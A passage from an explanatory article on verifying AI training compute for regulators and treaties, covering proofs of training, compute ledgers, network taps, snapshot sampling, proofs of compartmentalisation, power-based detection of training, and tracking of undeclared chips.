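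A developer could train for more steps than it declares. The published chain has one link for each declared step, so if the developer trains for another half a million steps between two links, only one link is false, and random sampling will almost certainly miss it. But if the extra steps ran on tapped machines, the tap will have recorded traffic that belongs to no declared step. The verifier should account for all recorded traffic, including traffic from steps it doesn't sample. The developer could also keep training after the last link. A regulator can detect this by requiring the deployed weights to match the final commitment.

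### Where the starting weights came from

Suppose the developer that trained its 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens did so on machines without a tap. It then commits to the resulting weights as $W_0$, declares a run on 10 trillion tokens and carries it out as declared on the tapped cluster. The checks on model size, data and number of steps all pass because the declarations are true. The first-step proof also passes because the run starts from $W_0$. The counter starts at zero and ends at $4.2 \times 10^{24}$.

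In this design, the commitment fixes the starting weights but doesn't show how the developer obtained them, and none of the thirteen open problems concerns their origin. For a compute threshold, this gap is more serious than most of the listed problems, because a developer can exploit it without breaking any cryptography or falsifying any training step.

This gap is also one of the easier ones to close when a run starts from scratch, because the relation can require that a public rule generate $W_0$ from a short seed. A 256-bit seed allows at most $2^{256}$ starting points, and the chance that any of them is a trained model is practically zero. The developer therefore can't search for a seed that produces a trained model, so for this purpose it doesn't matter who picks the seed.

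The proof does not need to cover all 70 billion weights. A trained model differs from the random one almost everywhere, so checking a few randomly chosen entries would expose a trained model. If the developer hid a small trained network in 0.1% of the weights (70 million), a random sample of 4,605 entries would miss it about 1% of the time. The developer could also give the seed and the rule to the verifier, who could regenerate $W_0$ and compute the commitment without any proof, but this would reveal the model's dimensions.

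A cruder test is to check the loss in the first step. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has a loss of about $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.8$ per token, while a trained language model usually has a loss of around 2. But a high loss is weak evidence that the model was untrained, because a developer could scramble a trained model's last layer to raise the loss and then repair the damage in the first few steps.

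Many runs start from an already trained model, and their counter must start at the compute used to train that model. If the earlier run has a proof, the verifier can check that the earlier run's final commitment equals the new $c_0$ and carry its total forward. In the two-stage example, the counter would start at $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ and pass $10^{25}$ after about 8.8 trillion of the 10 trillion new tokens. The chain of proofs must go back to a random initialization, or any compute used before the first proven run will be left out of the total.

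Adding up the compute behind a merged model can count shared training runs twice. Suppose a developer makes two variants of a base model that took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, spends $10^{24}$ on each variant and averages their weights. Adding the variants' totals gives $1.46 \times 10^{25}$, but this includes the base model twice. The machines carried out $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. To count each run once, the verifier needs a register of runs that shows which ones the variants share.

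The verifier has to rely on the original developer's reported figure, with its 30% margin, for models trained before any such system existed and for public models from other companies. The verifier can compare that figure with $6PD$ if the sizes of the model and its training data are known.

### Measuring what the chips did

Evidence of executed operations could reveal that a declaration is incomplete. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 would need about 3 million hours for the second stage of the example and about 7.4 million for both stages. If a cloud company's invoices show 7.4 million chip-hours and the developer has declared only the second stage, the developer would need to explain the difference. Ansari considers such billing records usable today, though they cover only one cloud company at a time and exclude machines that the developer owns.

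The chips could also do the counting. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari regards these as weak evidence if the chip's owner is dishonest, because the manufacturer built them for debugging and firmware can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

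Such a counter would still include evaluations, recomputed values and answers to customers, none of which count toward the EU's total. It would give an upper limit on the training a chip could have done, and the developer would have to justify any deductions.

### Proofs of useful work

Proofs of useful work offer cryptographic evidence that someone carried out a computation. They build on the method Bitcoin uses, in which participants hash one input after another until a result falls below a target. A winning hash is evidence of many attempts, but those attempts have no other use. In 2025, Ilan Komargodski and colleagues proposed a version in which the work is matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. To multiply $A$ by $B$, the developer does the following:

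1. It hashes both matrices together with a fresh public random value. The result determines two noise matrices, $E$ and $F$, with a simple structure that makes multiplying by them cheap.
2. It multiplies $A + E$ by $B + F$ in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results. Each hash below the target is a win.
3. It removes the noise to get the product it wanted.

The last step uses the identity

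$$AB = (A+E)(B+F) - AF - E(B+F).$$

With the matrices from the Freivalds example and the noise

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the noisy product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 6 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 36 \\ 64 & 64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting $AF$ and $E(B+F)$ leaves 19, 22, 43 and 50, the correct entries of $C$. For large matrices, these corrections take little computation compared with the product. The noise prevents a cheat from skipping the arithmetic by choosing matrices full of zeros.

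The number of wins gives an estimate of the work done. If one block in a million wins and the developer submits 1,000 wins, it has probably computed about a billion blocks, give or take 3%. This is evidence that the operations were executed, which a proof of training can't provide. Someone who bought or stole a trace would have to redo the multiplications, because the fresh random value changes the noise.

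This evidence depends on an unproved conjecture that no shortcut exists for computing the noisy products. The wins also don't show that the matrices belonged to a training run, since a developer could multiply the same two matrices repeatedly with new random values. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that the matrices behind each win match the commitments for a particular training step. In BF16, adding and then removing noise also changes the last digits of the result through rounding, so the method would conflict with bit-exact proofs unless the specification included the noise.

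The main difficulty with using proofs of useful work for a legal threshold is that wins establish only a minimum for the compute used. A developer that wants to appear to have used less can withhold its wins, or multiply its matrices in the ordinary way and produce none. Proofs of useful work are more promising for showing that a developer's declared chips were busy with declared work and had little capacity left for anything else (see "Showing that no other training took place").

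## Showing that no other training took place

If a developer's matrix products yield enough wins, it has good evidence that its declared chips were busy with declared work. It may need this evidence to support a claim that it did no forbidden training. That claim is much harder to establish than one about a single run.

### One witness or a complete inventory

"This run obeyed the rule" is a claim that something exists. In the notation for relations, it is

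$$\exists z:\ (s, z) \in R,$$

and a single witness is enough to establish it. "No run broke the rule" is a claim about every computation $r$ on every machine $m$ that the developer could have used:

$$\forall m,\ \forall r \text{ on } m:\ r \text{ obeys the rule}.$$

No single witness can establish that. A developer could prove a thousand permitted runs and leave out one forbidden run.

A developer that commits to a register of its training runs can prove in zero knowledge that no run on the register exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, but not that the register is complete. To check completeness, the verifier needs a full inventory of the machines and an account of how each one was used over time. Shavit proposed this approach in 2023, using proofs of which runs took place as part of the evidence that no forbidden run did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements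 About AI Development*, call it "compute accounting". The developer has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

### A ledger for 1,000 chips

Suppose a developer owns 1,000 H100 chips and a regulator wants an account of how they were used over 90 days. The chips have 2.16 million chip-hours available in that period. Each chip performs about $1.42 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour when running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers.

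| Entry | Chip-hours | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens | 843,000 | 39% | Proof of training |
| Answers to customers | 864,000 | 40% | Receipts and sampled proofs of inference |
| Idle or under repair | 216,000 | 10% | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 237,000 | 11% | None |

The unexplained hours are enough for $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which would train a model with 8 billion weights on 7 trillion tokens.

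Whether the unexplained hours matter depends on the rule. At this speed, all 1,000 chips can perform only $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days. If the rule forbids new runs above $10^{25}$ operations, a reliable count of the chips is enough, without any proofs. With 100,000 chips and the same shares, the unexplained hours would allow $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and to rule out such a run the regulator would need an explanation for about 97% of the chips' time. The regulator also has to add up the unexplained hours from successive periods, because a developer can save a checkpoint and continue in the next quarter.

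The developer can also inflate the entries. If its training run reached 55% of peak speed instead of 40%, it took only 613,000 hours. That leaves 22% of the hours unexplained, enough for $9.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations at the higher speed. The regulator should therefore convert proved operations into hours at the best speed the hardware can reach, not the speed the developer reports. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed for a given workload as an open research problem.

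A developer could use a proof of training to hide other work. It could buy a trace of a training run, prove the run, and use it to explain 843,000 hours in which its chips did something else. Before accepting the entry, the regulator needs evidence that the declared chips did the work, such as tap records or wins from useful work.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on checking that data centres only serve models, suggests accounting for more than 95% of computation, a threshold the example ledger would not meet. The essay's reasoning is that a country might hide about 5% of its chips anyway, so it would gain little by cheating with a smaller share of the computation at its declared sites.

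### Shavit's sampled snapshots

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors choose random chips and read the snapshots of model weights that the firmware has logged. The developer has to match each snapshot to the transcript of a declared training run. In the one-weight run, a snapshot of 0.2 matches the transcript after step 1, but a snapshot of 0.5 doesn't match any step, so the developer has to explain it.

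Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chips took part in a hidden run. If inspectors examine 40 random chips, the chance that they miss all 100 is about 1.4%. To detect the run, they also need an examined chip's log to contain a snapshot from it. If the firmware takes snapshots at random times, about once a day on average, the chance that a chip that spent ten days on the run has no snapshot from it is 0.005%.

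Random snapshots can also fill in the ledger. If 1,000 snapshots show no undeclared work, the regulator can be 95% confident that such work took up less than 0.3% of chip time. For the 1,000 chips, that is at most about 6,500 chip-hours, enough to train a model with a billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens. The number of snapshots needed for a given percentage limit does not grow with the number of chips.

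This calculation assumes that the firmware is honest and that inspectors can choose from all the chips. Shavit therefore relies on hardware to attest to the firmware and on supply-chain monitoring to ensure that every new chip is listed. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit acknowledges that these chips set a minimum size for the runs the system can detect. The system must also rule out false transcripts that lead to the same snapshot, much like the forged logs in unlearning.

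### Taps and isolated rooms

The MIRI design, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, is for rival states that trust neither each other's chips nor any shared ones. It works as follows:

1. The developer's chips are in closed groups that can communicate with the outside only through tapped links. For serving customers, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. The taps hash all traffic across those links. The verifier receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
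3. The verifier later picks random hashes, and the developer enters the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre.
4. Three small clusters in the room rerun the computation. The developer's side trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. If the clusters agree, the room releases a minimal result, such as the hashes of any suspicious data.

The fast chips in these clusters don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple device sends them the inputs but not the claimed output, then compares their output with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

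Rerunning the recorded work shows that the declared entries are true, but the group may also have done unrecorded work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a tap of this kind, notes that tapping the external network prevents the export of hidden workloads' results but does not directly prevent the workloads themselves. A developer could train within one group and produce no suspicious traffic until it tried to move the weights out.

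MIRI therefore adds checks on spare capacity. The verifier can fill a machine's free memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A machine that had overwritten the data with a secret model could not return them in time. Filling a whole group's working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling its drives takes hours. Another check, "resource accounting", would compare the memory and computation that the declared work needs with what the hardware can provide. This is another form of the ledger, but the draft only sketches it and leaves the details to other researchers' unpublished work.

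Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data during training. Either a closed group would have to be as large as the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to cover the cluster's much busier internal links. In a discussion of the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training can be verified. Cankaya also agrees with a reader that the design needs chip tracking, which the draft leaves out.

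False alarms are another weakness. The design relies on deterrence, assuming that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Another reader objected that a cheat could hide among frequent false alarms and wait for the verifier to start ignoring anomalies. MIRI recognises that faults must be told apart from cheating but has no agreed procedure for doing so.

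### Proofs of compartmentalisation

A verifier may not need to know how a chip was used every hour if it can show that nothing leaving the data centre could have come from a large training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is based on this idea. Its method is meant to show that no frontier training took place while still letting developers serve customers and keep their secrets.

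The definition starts from a frozen program $P$, which includes the model's weights and is fixed by a commitment. A workload is compartmentalised if its traffic splits into pairs of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ such that

$$y_i = P(x_i), \qquad |x_i| \le a, \qquad |y_i| \le b, \qquad \mathrm{cost}(P, x_i) \le c.$$

Each output must follow from the frozen program and a small input, with limited computation.

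Each answer to a customer is the output of one small computation. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 20 kilobytes, and a model with 70 billion weights needs about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations to process it. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 billion times as many operations, so the finished weights can't be the output of one small computation.

Splitting the training into small steps doesn't help. In the one-weight run, suppose the frozen program contains the starting weight of 0. The second step can produce 0.72 only if its input includes either both examples or the intermediate weight of 0.2. In a large run, the input would have to include either an ever-growing list of examples or all the current weights and the optimiser's averages. For a model with 70 billion weights, the weights and averages take up about 700 gigabytes with AdamW in a common format,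 or 35 million times as much data as the conversation.

To check the property, the verifier can record hashes of the traffic, have the developer divide the traffic into input-output pairs, and choose some pairs at random. A separate machine must then reproduce each chosen output from its input and the frozen program, within the limits. The developer can own this machine, because the verifier only needs to compare hashes and resource use and doesn't have to read the weights or conversations. The verifier must still trust the devices that make the hashes and enforce the limits.

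The paper argues that no data centre could pass its protocols during a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to evade them. This is a strong claim because it covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Whether it holds in practice depends largely on the limits $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have to allow long documents and perhaps video. The program also has to stay unchanged, because a developer who could commit to new weights every minute could include the result of another training step in each commitment.

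Restricting traffic can enforce a similar separation without rerunning anything. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside. They consider this approach especially promising because it requires no access to the developer's code. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending one uncompressed BF16 gradient for a model with 70 billion weights would take 16 days. Compression and less frequent exchanges would reduce the delay, so the safe limit depends on progress in training methods. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes combining traffic limits with a router that sends each request to a random group of chips. This is meant to obstruct training that splits one model across several groups.

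Compartmentalisation and traffic limits are useful for data centres whose operators claim to do no large training runs. A developer with permission to train needs another way to account for the chips it uses.

### Detecting training from power use

Power readings can also help check a claim that a site only serves customers. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips work through each step together, so the whole facility's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second.

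They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. The strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but observing for a full day still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same loss.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation would cause about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The day-long test is more practical because its false-alarm rate is 0.1% per run. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying workloads from power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to hide them. The new results justify more optimism. However, the method still needs testing on real data centres, and it would not distinguish permitted from forbidden training.

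### Rerunning or proving

Verifiers can check a sampled entry in the ledger by rerunning the computation or by asking for a zero-knowledge proof of it. MIRI prefers rerunning for now, with proofs as a fallback if they mature. One reason is that proving is slow. The draft cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a pass through 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Another is that reproducing the exact rounding of a chip's floating-point additions inside a proof is still an open problem. Inspectors can also run any program in an isolated room, so if they think of a new question a year later, they can run a new check on the stored records, while a proof system would need new equations.

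An advantage of proofs is that no verifier-controlled machine ever handles the developer's data. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". MIRI agrees that rivals should not try to build a shared trusted processor, and notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The three separate clusters avoid the need for a shared processor, but the room still contains verifier-controlled machines that read weights and customer data. MIRI concedes that there is practically no tolerance for leaks from the room. The tap-based design from June 2026 avoids this danger by using proofs, and its designers argue that frontier training can be verified this way.

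By MIRI's own figures, proofs can be practical for checking inference. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the declared answers broke the rules. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds per request in batches of 24, for texts of up to 1,024 tokens. At that speed, 100 H100s could produce about 930,000 proofs a day, which would lower that limit to about 0.0003%.

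The argument that proofs of inference take too much computation has therefore become weak, although FlashProve covers an integer copy of the model. For training, rerunning is still the more realistic option, because nobody has a working proof of a full training step for a large language model. One reader of the MIRI draft doubted that developers could make every part of a training system reproducible. If they can't, exact proofs of what the hardware computed will face the same difficulty.

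The choice of method affects privacy and cost more than completeness. Either method can confirm that sampled entries in the ledger are true, but it can't detect a chip that the ledger leaves out.

### Chips that nobody declared

If a country had a million H100s and hid 5% of them, those 50,000 chips could perform $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, which is more than California's threshold. Perfect records from the other 950,000 would not reveal the hidden chips.

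Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to find, because few companies make advanced chips. Training can also be spread over many sites, so inspectors may have to include places with only a few thousand chips. An inventory could begin with production records and physical counts. Inspectors could then use cameras to check that the chips stay in place.

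Baker and colleagues divide the wider problem into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. The second part covers both unexplained work at known data centres and hidden collections of chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what the chips did | Insecure chips and untrusted suppliers |
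| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites or runs known to staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people can lie undetected |
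| National intelligence | Evidence from informants, intercepted messages and computer networks | Hard for third parties to check |

Inspectors can install taps and power meters only at sites they know about, so the last three layers are particularly important for finding hidden sites. If 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Those measures would also weaken the interviews, so the layers can fail together.

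Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of counting hidden assets. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the median error of their past estimates of things such as tanks and warheads at 15% or less. According to the essay, AI chips would probably be easier to count than missiles, but an outsider probably couldn't tell whether China had diverted 5% of its computing power to secret sites.

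Baker and colleagues are more confident about what a finished system could do. They think each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own and that states could eventually combine all six with substantial redundancy. They limit this claim to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they don't give a probability of catching a violation. States could introduce the staff-based layers with relatively little preparation, but they call the effectiveness of those layers unclear. They expect that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the hardware and analysis.
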